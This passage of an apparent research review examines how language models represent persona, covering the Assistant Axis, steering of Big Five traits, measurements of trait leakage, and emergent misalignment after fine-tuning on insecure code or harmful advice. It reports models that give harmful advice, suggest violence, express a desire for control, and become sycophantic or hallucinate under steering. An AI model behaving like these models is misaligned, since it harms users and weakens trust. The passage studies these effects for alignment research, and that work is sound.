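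Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to take on a new identity. Given the role of an economist and asked about its origins, an unsteered Qwen answered that Alibaba had developed it, while a steered Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama's new identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman.

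Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Gemma, playing a judge, wrote, "I am the gavel". Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, suggests in its summary that this style may be a shared behaviour at the extreme of average role-play. That seems plausible, since the far end of the axis is an average over hundreds of characters and steering exaggerates whatever they share. But the style could also result from pushing activations far outside their normal range.

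Another experiment used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful character and then ask a harmful question. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced harmful replies. Some models refused slightly more often, but in most cases the model still answered and redirected the subject toward something harmless. Steering away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful replies only slightly, perhaps because it was already high.

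*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports similar effects in Qwen 3 32B with a different prompt that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. Across nine languages, steering toward the assistant lowered the share of replies that gave clear help with a harmful request from 51% to 23%, and steering away from it raised the share to 58%.

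Steering along the first principal component had much the same effects as steering along the Assistant Axis, although the two directions are up to about 45° apart at the middle layer. The experiments therefore show that some direction near these two influences role-play, but not that the model uses the Assistant Axis in particular.

### Does the axis exist before post-training?

A base model, which has only been through pre-training, has no default assistant. If the axis is already meaningful in such a model, post-training cannot have created it from scratch. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways.

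The researchers first steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along an axis taken from the post-trained versions. The models completed each opening, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. When steered toward the assistant end, they wrote more often as therapists, consultants and others in supportive or professional roles, and less often as speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Energetic and anxious traits became less common in Gemma's completions, as did creative and curious traits in Llama's.

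The direction therefore has a related meaning in the base models, where it is associated with helpful people. Lu and colleagues think that other associations, such as being an AI, come later. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training mostly selects and refines a character from pre-training.

The other test repeated the PCA in the base version of Gemma. Because base models do not reliably follow role prompts, Lu and colleagues fed it the post-trained version's responses. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the default assistant again lay at one end of the first. Since both models processed identical text, this shows that the base model already represented the difference between a bard's reply and an analyst's in nearly the same way, but not that it would produce the same range of characters in its own text.

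Vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.99 between the two versions. That is less impressive if Lu and colleagues did not subtract the average first, because a large component shared by all the vectors inflates their cosine similarities.

Anthropic's summary says that the Assistant Axes of the base and post-trained models looked very similar. The evidence is narrower, since the paper compares the directions only in Gemma and relies on text from the post-trained model.

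### How much depends on the list of roles

The order of the components depends on the list of roles, just as it depends on the list of traits in Geng and colleagues' analysis. Lu and colleagues' list has many helpful professionals and many fantastical characters, so a large contrast between the two groups is not surprising. They acknowledge that the list is probably incomplete, but argue that the low dimensionality suggests they have captured important components. This does not follow for components their list leaves out. A list of only sailors might also vary along only a few dimensions, but it would reveal very little about how a model represents teachers.

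A different list of roles can produce a different first component. *The Granularity Axis (2026)* studied social roles ordered by scale, from micro to macro, in Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scale direction overlapped only slightly with the assistant direction, with cosines of 0.23 and 0.35. After the researchers removed that overlap, the scale direction still had alignments of 0.94 and 0.90 with the first component. When they instead removed scale from the assistant direction, the remainder had almost no alignment with the first component.

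These models are smaller than the ones Lu and colleagues used, so the list may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the second component in their Qwen and Llama models runs from swarms and hives to individual people, which sounds similar to scale. Adding more institutions and groups to their list might have made it the first component.

The Assistant Axis depends much less on the list of roles, because it is a difference between two averages. Changing the roles affects only one of them, and a random sample of varied roles has roughly the same average as the full list. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B from 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 questions, without the prompts that tell the model to respond as itself. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two runs of their own procedure.

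When the assistant was contrasted with only five roles from near the opposite end, the cosine was still 0.831. All these roles came from the original list, so the tests do not cover a completely different kind of list. But they suggest that a developer can find roughly the same axis with fewer than 275 roles. Whether this axis is also the main dimension of character does depend on which characters are on the list.

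Language affects the axis more than the number of roles does. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts into 30 other languages and computed an axis in each. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. It was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise probably does not explain the Swahili result, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine similarity of 0.886. Poor translation might explain some of it, because a language model translated the prompts and no native speakers checked the translations.

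Chinese is an exception to the pattern. It has plenty of text on the web, but its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one. The Chinese axis was also the longest of the 31, so the default assistant and the other characters are especially far apart in that language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may also have a rule-following component, since Qwen models avoid some politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

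### Style, role-play or values

The steering tests support the view that the axis measures role-play, but role vectors also capture writing style. They average over every token of a reply, so they include stylistic differences between characters such as a bard and an evaluator. If fantastical characters produce more poetic text, the axis will partly track how poetic the text is, regardless of which character the model is playing.

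Yoo and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen 3 32B using the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a direction disposes a model to produce. For the English axis, the top words at the assistant end included "recommendations", "activities" and "assistance", while those at the other end included Chinese words for "eternal", "forever" and "astonishing". They also compared the axes with a large set of features, which are directions that another method had found in the model's activations. A feature for explanatory or encyclopedic phrasing was among the closest to the assistant end in 28 of the 31 languages, and one for vivid, poetic language was among the closest to the opposite end in 24. These feature descriptions are only a rough guide, because a language model wrote them, mostly from English examples.

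The default assistant's position in other languages also suggests that the axis measures more than role-play. In languages with less web text, its ordinary replies lay closer to the role-playing end of the English axis, even though it hadn't been asked to play a role. Yoo and colleagues think this could mean that the model is easier to push into a role in those languages. Alternatively, the English axis may pick up differences in the text that are unrelated to persona. In either case, a position closer to the role-playing end of the English axis does not show that the model has left its default character.

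Some evidence suggests that persona is more than style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* compared eight shared dimensions of persona with eight of style. The overlap was 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the 0.0016 expected by chance, but about 82% of the persona dimensions' content lay outside the style dimensions. These dimensions differ from the Assistant Axis, whose overlap with style could be larger or smaller. A direct test would vary style and role separately, for instance by having the default assistant write poems and a ghost write business reports. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end, which suggests that style alone might have a considerable effect.

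The case that the axis mainly measures good values is weaker. Lu and colleagues note that the angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon is more likely to help with harmful requests. If values were the main factor, the angel should be close and the demon far away. In Qwen, the contrast between caregivers and saboteurs appears on the third component rather than the first.

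Some steered replies to harmful prompts also look more like a change of subject than a sign of better values. One prompt gave Qwen the role of a business owner who evades taxes and asked how to reduce overhead costs. The unsteered model described shell companies, while the steered one recommended negotiating with suppliers and outsourcing IT support. The steered reply is harmless, but it could come from a model that has simply returned to giving ordinary business advice. These are selected examples, and in other cases the steered model refused outright, which is closer to what we would expect from a model with good values.

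The axis partly reflects values, since steering base models toward the assistant end made speakers describe themselves as kinder. But much of this effect could come from the professions at that end, such as therapists and coaches, who are expected to be kind. *Many Are My Names (2026)* broke the assistant down into separate features and found that a character can keep the assistant's traits while playing another role. A character's distance from the assistant therefore does not indicate which of the assistant's values it has lost. At least in Qwen, a developer would also have to measure the third component to distinguish a caregiver from a saboteur.

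## Steering one trait and measuring the others

Researchers who steer one trait and score the replies for several others report that the other traits often change too, but less uniformly than they would if character varied along a single axis.

### The Big Five at ten strengths

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara steered 14 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, toward and away from each of the Big Five traits. To build a direction, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 500 short first-person statements that express a trait, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness, and 500 that express its opposite. They fed each statement to the model being steered as its own answer to "Tell me about yourself", averaged the activations in each group, and took half the difference between the averages. One unit of steering therefore equals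 the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to either one, which makes strengths comparable across layers and models.

The researchers raised the steering strength one unit at a time until the text stopped being fluent, and kept the layer and strength with the strongest effect. They then scored replies for all five traits at ten evenly spaced strengths from zero to that maximum. The replies answer short scenarios that end in a question such as "What would you do?" They begin with "I would" and have at most 64 tokens. The smallest Gemma model gave almost no valid results, which left 13 models.

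With five traits and two directions, this makes 130 trends for the steered trait and 520 for the other four. The table gives the share of trends that a straight line fits well. R² is the proportion of the variation in the ten scores that the line accounts for.

| R² of at least | Steered trait | Other traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 48% | 13% |
| 0.85 | 89% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 96% | 56% |

The steered trait changes fairly steadily with steering strength. The column for the other traits is harder to interpret, because a poor fit can mean that there was no spillover, if the trait stayed flat apart from noise, or that there was some, if the trait rose and then fell.

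*The Steerable Self* reports similar control over traits in small Llama models. Adding a difference in average activations could consistently raise or lower Big Five scores, and it increased the judge's average scores by about 25% at the best layer. Directions from trained classifiers did not reliably change behaviour.

### What the leakage score measures

Blas and colleagues summarise the side effects in a leakage score, λ. For every steered trait i and other trait j, they correlate the two traits' scores over the ten strengths. They do this once for steering toward i (r↑) and once for steering away from it (r↓), average the two correlations, drop the sign, and average over all pairs:

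λ = average over all pairs of |(r↑ + r↓) / 2|

They used only trends with an R² of at least 0.75. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Usable trends (of 50) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 37 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29 | 0.6 |

The paper describes the leakage λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but λ is a correlation, so it doesn't measure how far they move. If steering raises extraversion from 1 to 5 in equal steps, and openness also rises in equal steps, their correlation is 1 whether openness goes from 3.0 to 3.1 or from 1 to 5. A leakage of 0.7 shows that the other traits move quite consistently with the steered one, but the movements could be too small for a user to notice. A value below 1 also doesn't show that steering affects its target most, because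 the target's correlation with itself is 1 by definition.

Selecting only usable trends also raises λ. Each usable trend has a correlation of at least 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) with the steering strength, ignoring the sign. Any two such trends must therefore have a correlation with each other of at least 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in absolute value, so a usable pair cannot show a leakage below 0.5 in any single run.

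The average can be lower only if r↑ and r↓ have opposite signs and cancel. This happens when, for example, agreeableness falls both when the model becomes more extraverted and when it becomes less so. The 0.4 for Qwen3-8B suggests that it had some pairs like this. Because steering in either direction causes the fall, it isn't a link between agreeableness and extraversion, and it is reasonable for λ to exclude it.

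### Which traits move together

The same experiment tested whether side effects follow the Big Two, which groups the Big Five traits into stability and plasticity. Blas and colleagues steered each trait in both directions and counted a pair of traits as a match only if all four correlations had the predicted sign.

| Pair | Prediction | Models that match (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Same direction | 10 |
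| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Opposite directions | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Same direction | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Opposite directions | 1 |

Of 52 cases, 24 (46%) matched, and no model matched on all four pairs. Matching all four is a strict criterion, because random signs would do so only one time in 16. The total also seems to count a few cases with too little usable data as failures. The result is good evidence against a pattern that holds in every model, but it does not show that the traits are unrelated; steering usually moves agreeableness and conscientiousness together, for example.

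The Big Two and a single axis from bad to good character predict the same four signs, if the good end of the axis has high agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness and low neuroticism. The failed predictions are therefore evidence against both views.

These side effects do not closely match the overlap between trait directions either. Extraversion and openness overlapped most in Bhandari and colleagues' table of cosines, but steering moved them together in only four of the 13 models. Some mismatch is expected, because the two studies built their directions differently and mostly used different models. But Ong and colleagues compared cosines and side effects in the same models, and also found that cosines predict side effects poorly.

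### Three effects that resemble spillover

The score for an unsteered trait can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with a link between traits.

Steering can damage the text in general. Requiring a minimum level of fluency helps, but the classifier Blas and colleagues used for this tests whether sentences are acceptable English, not whether they make sense in context. In one of their samples, an essay about *Finding Nemo*, they switched to a sadism direction partway through. The essay stays readable but turns Nemo's father into a sadist who enjoys the fear of his captive audience.

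Steering can also change a model's abilities, whichever trait is steered. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) induced high and low levels of each Big Five trait in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They did this by changing the activity of selected neurons rather than adding a direction to the residual stream. All ten settings lowered average accuracy on BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, and low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 percentage points. All ten also raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 11 to 15 points.

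If high and low extraversion both improve a score, the cause is probably something that all the interventions share, such as a change in the length or format of replies, rather than extraversion itself. To isolate the effect of the trait, the researchers subtracted accuracy at the low setting from accuracy at the high one. The absolute differences averaged about 12 points for openness and extraversion, 8 for agreeableness, 6 for conscientiousness and 4 for neuroticism. The interventions therefore seem to have both shared and trait-specific effects.

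The same subtraction works for spillover between traits. Let Δ₊ be the change in trait B when a researcher steers toward trait A, and Δ₋ the change when steering away from it:

specific effect = (Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 2

general effect = (Δ₊ + Δ₋) / 2

For instance, if steering toward formality lowers warmth by 12 points and steering away from formality lowers it by 8, the specific effect is −2 and the general effect is −10. A researcher who steered only toward formality would report a spillover of −12.

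Scores that reach the top of their scale cause a different problem. In Blas and colleagues' search for the best settings, openness reached the maximum of 5.0 in nine of the 13 models, and extraversion in eight. In Qwen3-1.7B, conscientiousness started at about 3.7, so steering could raise it by only 1.3 points, but lowered it by 2.3. Once a steered trait has reached 5.0, more steering can still change the other traits. The side effects then look large compared with the main effect, which the scale may understate. A ceiling can also hide spillover. If a model already has the maximum score for conscientiousness, steering toward agreeableness cannot raise that score.

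The ceiling of a rating scale can also distort the subtraction above. If warmth starts at the maximum and steering away from formality would have raised it, Δ₋ will be zero, and half of the real effect will appear as a general one. This could be common, because assistants often score near the desirable end of a scale by default.

The third possibility is that the judge confuses the traits. During their search, Blas and colleagues replaced the LLM judge with a small classifier for each trait, trained on the same statements used to build the steering direction. The Big Five classifiers were 94.5% to 99% accurate on held-out statements, but the task was only to tell a trait from its opposite. The extraversion classifier never had to distinguish an extraverted statement from an open or agreeable one. If all three kinds of statement sound cheerful, the extraversion score could rise when the model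 becomes more open, even if a person would see no change in extraversion.

Blas and colleagues acknowledge that these classifiers are biased and mainly respond to style, and they used GPT-5.1 as the judge in their final comparison of steering methods. A better judge reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ong and colleagues checked whether the scores for two traits rise and fall together in unsteered replies, which shows how much of a pattern could come from the judge.

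### Default traits and traits that steering can add

Zeng and colleagues applied persona vectors to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the traits by their scores without steering, on a scale from 0 to 100, and by how much those scores rose at the highest steering strength, α = 2.5.

| Label | Score without steering | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
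| Steerable | Under 70 | 10 or more, with an upward trend in at least one layer |
| Intractable | Under 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector |

The traits come from four areas. The counts are in the order steerable, natural, intractable.

| Area | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17 traits, such as empathy) | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| General (19 traits, including malice, sycophancy, hallucination and the Big Five) | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
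| Primary teaching (8 traits, such as patience) | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Work as an agent (9 traits, such as resourcefulness) | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b exclude malice because the standard extraction method did not work for that trait. Moving the thresholds by five points in either direction changed the labels of at most ten traits per model and did not change the overall pattern.

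Steering had the largest effects on behaviour that developers try to train out of an assistant. In Qwen3-8B, it raised exaggeration by 42 points, rudeness by 41 and hallucination by 39. In gpt-oss-20b, it raised exaggeration by 46 points and sycophancy by 33. The nine agent traits rose by an average of only 4 points in Qwen3-8B and 2 in gpt-oss-20b.

This contrast is partly a ceiling effect. A trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points, so it cannot count as steerable even if its vector works well. A small gain therefore does not show that the trait is hard to change. Steering the model away from its natural traits would be a fairer test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically.

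The label "natural" also depends on the questions. One of the humour questions is "Tell me a joke", and almost any assistant will reply to that with humour. Humour counts as natural in gpt-oss-20b even though adding the humour vector lowered the humour score by 27 points, because the definition sets no limit on how far a natural trait's score can fall.

The default traits are mostly desirable. A clinical psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. None of the ten marked as undesirable were natural. One person's judgment is limited evidence, but it fits the idea that many undesirable traits are departures from the same default, which can make their vectors overlap.

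### Steering two traits at once

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the 19 general traits, 171 pairs in all. They added both vectors at layer 20, each at α = 2.5, and compared each trait's score with the highest score it reached when they steered it alone. They used three labels:

- Constructive: both traits score at least 50, and neither loses more than 20 points.
- Dominant: one trait scores at least 50, and the other loses more than 20 points.
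- Destructive: both traits lose more than 20 points.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average of the two scores added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits (3 pairs) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| One natural, one steerable (48) | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| Two steerable traits (120) | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |
| All pairs (171) | 64 | 67 | 40 | |

The definitions of "dominant" and "destructive" overlap. If one trait falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 90 to 30, the pair fits both definitions, so the number of pairs counted under each label depends partly on which label takes precedence.

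All 40 destructive outcomes involved two steerable traits. A steerable trait gets its high score from its vector, and a second vector can disrupt that effect. A natural trait scores at least 70 without a vector. A pair with one natural and one steerable trait would collapse only if the steerable trait's vector suppressed the natural trait by more than 20 points and also failed to produce its own trait. Zeng and colleagues found that, at worst, the model kept the natural trait and lost the steerable one in these mixed pairs.

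However, only three of the 19 traits are natural in Qwen3-8B, so the 51 pairs without a collapse amount to far fewer than 51 independent tests. One of the three is talkativeness, which may survive because a long, rambling reply is still talkative even when it makes little sense.

The destructive pairs often combine surprisingly similar traits. Zeng and colleagues' examples are anger with malice, malice with sarcasm, and malice with sycophancy. A character can easily be both angry and malicious, and on a one-axis view, steering toward either trait should strengthen both. The vectors in destructive pairs also had the highest average cosine similarity, at 0.24, compared with 0.13 in constructive pairs and −0.02 in dominant ones. If the traits collapsed because opposing vectors cancelled, the cosines should have been negative.

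Too much steering is a more likely explanation for pairs like these. Adding two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.24 gives a vector √(2 + 2 × 0.24) ≈ 1.57 times as long as either. If both have a strength of 2.5, their combined push is as large as that of a single vector at about 3.9. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence in a similar model had collapsed at 2.5 for some traits. The three labels use only trait scores, so they cannot distinguish conflicting traits from an incoherent reply. Repeating the experiment at half the strength, with coherence scores, would help separate these explanations. If anger and malice then strengthened each other, their collapse at full strength would not be evidence for or against a shared axis.

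### Whether single directions add up to a joint one

Adding two vectors assumes that the direction for a combination of traits is the sum of the directions for each trait. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight traits from Carl Jung's psychology: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extroverted form. They had three small models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire that scores each trait from 0 to 100.

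For a single trait, they took the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest, and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. For a combination of two traits, they ranked the characters by the sum of both scores and did the same. This gives a joint direction, u₁₂, that does not assume anything about the single directions u₁ and u₂. They then looked for the weights that best reproduce it:

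u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

Across twelve combinations, the two matching directions approximated the joint one better than unrelated directions did, but a substantial part remained unexplained.

If activations change in proportion to the trait scores, and the scores follow a bell curve, then the joint direction is exactly a weighted sum of the single-trait directions, with nothing left over. The remainder could therefore mean that some combinations of traits have features of their own. For example, a character who is both imaginative and logical might talk about inventions, which neither trait would suggest by itself.

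But noise would also leave a remainder, because each direction comes from only 20 characters, and the highest scorers on the sum are often different characters from the highest scorers on either trait. One way to estimate the noise is to compute the direction for the same trait from two different sets of 20 characters and measure how much the results differ. The remainder would be evidence that the combination has something extra only if it were larger than that difference.

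Zai and colleagues also leave open whether the unexplained part affects behaviour. If the weighted sum steers the model as well as the joint direction does, the unexplained part would not matter to a developer.

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) compared Big Five directions in a Llama and a Mistral model under constraints ranging from none to fully perpendicular. Zai and colleagues cite it as showing that making directions perpendicular does not guarantee that they will affect behaviour independently.

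### What a model reports and what it does

Zai and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the effects of steering. This assumes that a model's answers about itself reflect how it behaves. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for risk-taking in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built directions for the trait from four kinds of material and applied each direction to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

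They measured behaviour with two games in which a player can win more by taking more risk, either by turning over more cards or by pumping up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one that asks directly about risky activities. Each effect is the difference in outcome between steering toward risk and steering away from it, which removes most of any general damage from steering. They also steered with random directions, expressed every effect in standard deviations of the random effects on the same outcome, and counted only effects larger than 3.5 standard deviations.

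| Source of the direction | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (general), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers | 0.4 | 8.9 |

These numbers allow a simple spillover calculation. Directions from the model's own choices moved behaviour by 42.1 units and self-report by 1.8, so the spillover from behaviour to self-report is

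1.8 / 42.1 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

The ends of the published 95% intervals give a range for the ratio of about 1.5% (0.9 / 59.6) to 9% (2.5 / 27.7). The measured spillover of 1.8 is also below the threshold of 3.5, so the true spillover could be zero. For directions from Big Five profiles, the spillover from self-report to behaviour is also about 4% (0.4 / 8.9). Because the two outcomes have different units, these ratios compare each effect with the effect of a random push on the same outcome.

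A leakage score like Blas and colleagues' could make a small spillover look large. If self-report rose slightly but steadily as behaviour changed, the correlation between them would be close to 1, even with a spillover of 4%.

The directions that moved behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that moved self-report, and the effects hardly changed when Kocielnik and colleagues removed the overlap between the two kinds. Directions built from game instructions moved both outcomes. However, one of the instructions was to flip as many cards as possible, so a direction built from it may partly represent "choose a larger number". After the researchers removed such cues, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for directions built from the model's own choices. They could also combine a direction of each kind to move self-report and behaviour together or in opposite ways.

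Chen, Arditi and colleagues' persona-vector method was one of those based on descriptions of a risk-taking person. Like the other description-based methods, it had no detectable effect on the games in any of the four models, even with stronger steering. For this trait, at least, a persona vector can make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without making it take more risks.

Risk-taking did not have a single direction either. Directions derived from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. The card and balloon games may require different kinds of decisions, and a direction from one could capture how to play that game rather than a general willingness to take risks. The study also covers only single decisions, measured from the probabilities of the possible answers, so longer tasks might give a different result.

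The gap matters for the Big Five results because most of them rely on a model's answers about what it is like or would do. Blas and colleagues' scenarios are closer to behaviour than a questionnaire is, and the choice of test affected their results. The steering method that had the strongest effect in 90% of comparisons on the scenarios did so in only 47% on a questionnaire. But even in the scenarios, the model only describes what it would do. If steering toward agreeableness makes a model answer that it would be more careful, researchers would still have to give it a task that requires care to find out whether it is.

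## Fine-tuning on harmful data: one shared direction or many

Researchers choose the direction in a steering experiment, but when they fine-tune a model on harmful examples, the training process determines it, and the resulting change can reach far beyond the examples. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Most of it disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

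If fine-tuning a model on insecure code, bad medical advice or risky financial advice shifts it in the same direction each time, malice looks like a single axis along which many kinds of training can move a model. If each dataset instead shifts the model in its own direction, "misaligned" is a label for several different changes.

### One direction or ten features

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued for a shared direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the 2025 study computed a direction in each misaligned model as a difference of average activations, and that the cosines between directions from models trained on different datasets were mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that these directions could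 suppress misalignment across models. Both descriptions are second-hand, but if they are accurate, the result is close to what a one-axis view predicts.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the concepts behind the change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code and on questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each field had separate datasets of correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. All the incorrect datasets caused misalignment, and the correct ones did not.

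To compare the model before and after, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few active "latents" from a very large set. Each latent has its own direction in activation space. They narrowed down 2.1 million latents as follows:

1. Measure how much each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts rises after fine-tuning, and keep 1,000 candidates.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each candidate, and keep those that cause the most misalignment while no more than 10% of replies are incoherent.
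3. Check that steering the other way suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

This left ten latents. The strongest, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the others represent kinds of sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. OpenAI's summary of its research refers to "a misaligned persona feature", but the paper describes several.

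The ten latents may not correspond to ten separate axes. Their number depends on where the researchers stopped filtering. The autoencoder also has 2.1 million latents, far more than the model has dimensions, so many of their directions must overlap. Wang and colleagues report that the directions of the main persona latents are much more similar to each other than those of random latents are, but not equivalent.

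The latents' different effects are better evidence for several axes. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less factual, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. The datasets also activated different mixtures of latents. Obviously incorrect advice tended to activate sarcasm latents, and subtly incorrect advice tended to activate a latent for understatement. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Wang and colleagues could not match any model's pattern of misbehaviour to a single latent.

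*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar variety in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature could produce misalignment rates of up to 62%. One direction can therefore be enough to cause misalignment, even if others can cause it too.

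### Three kinds of bad advice

Later work confirms that some datasets have very similar effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. The shifts in their activations scored 0.90 on an index of shared direction, versus 0.11 for matched random changes to the model.

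Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share internal mechanisms. They trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B on the same three kinds of advice and computed a misalignment direction in each resulting model. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved toward the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction.

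Three of the five most effective heads were the same in all three models. If each model's five had been drawn at random from the 368 candidates, we would expect about 0.001 heads to appear in all three sets. Some additional overlap is expected, though, because the models started from the same network and some heads have more influence than others in any version of it.

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads affect behaviour by replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model.

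| Misaligned replies | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to misalignment, although more than half of it remained in the medical model. Coherence did not fall.

The three shared heads also function partly the same way across the fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and measured the second model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. On average, the transplants restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the second model's own heads. The transplant from the medical model to the finance model was the weakest.

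This experiment used only nine test prompts, and the medical model had written all the answer pairs. Haseeb and Tahir also used answers from the medical model to compute all three directions, which probably made the directions more alike. Shared heads also do not imply a shared direction. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, the same three heads carried traits as different as malice and humour.

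### Insecure code breaks the pattern

In all three advice datasets, a user asks for a recommendation and the assistant gives a bad one. To test whether the shared direction persists when the format changes, Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that return the same advice. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant says it likes, for example, out-of-tune recorder solos. The table gives cosines between the misalignment directions of models trained on different data, averaged over layers.

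| Model | Training data | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

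The format of the fine-tuning data seems to affect the resulting direction more than its harmfulness does. Fine-tuning on a harmless liking for bad music produces a direction closer to the one from dangerous medical advice than fine-tuning on the same medical advice in code does.

Noise could explain some of the low values. With the same content, the code format produced about half as much misalignment as the advice format, and a weaker effect gives a less reliable direction. But noise would have to make up nearly all of the insecure-code direction to bring a true cosine of 0.77 down to −0.04.

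A second test makes noise an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues took the Olmo model trained on medical advice and removed the part of its activations along a given direction. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. Removing a meaningless direction should have had little effect, since it is only one of thousands of dimensions, but a comparison with random directions would have made this more certain.

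The high cosine similarities in Soligo and colleagues' study may therefore arise because the datasets are alike, rather than because all misalignment shares one direction. This would be expected if misalignment has several axes.

### A shared subspace

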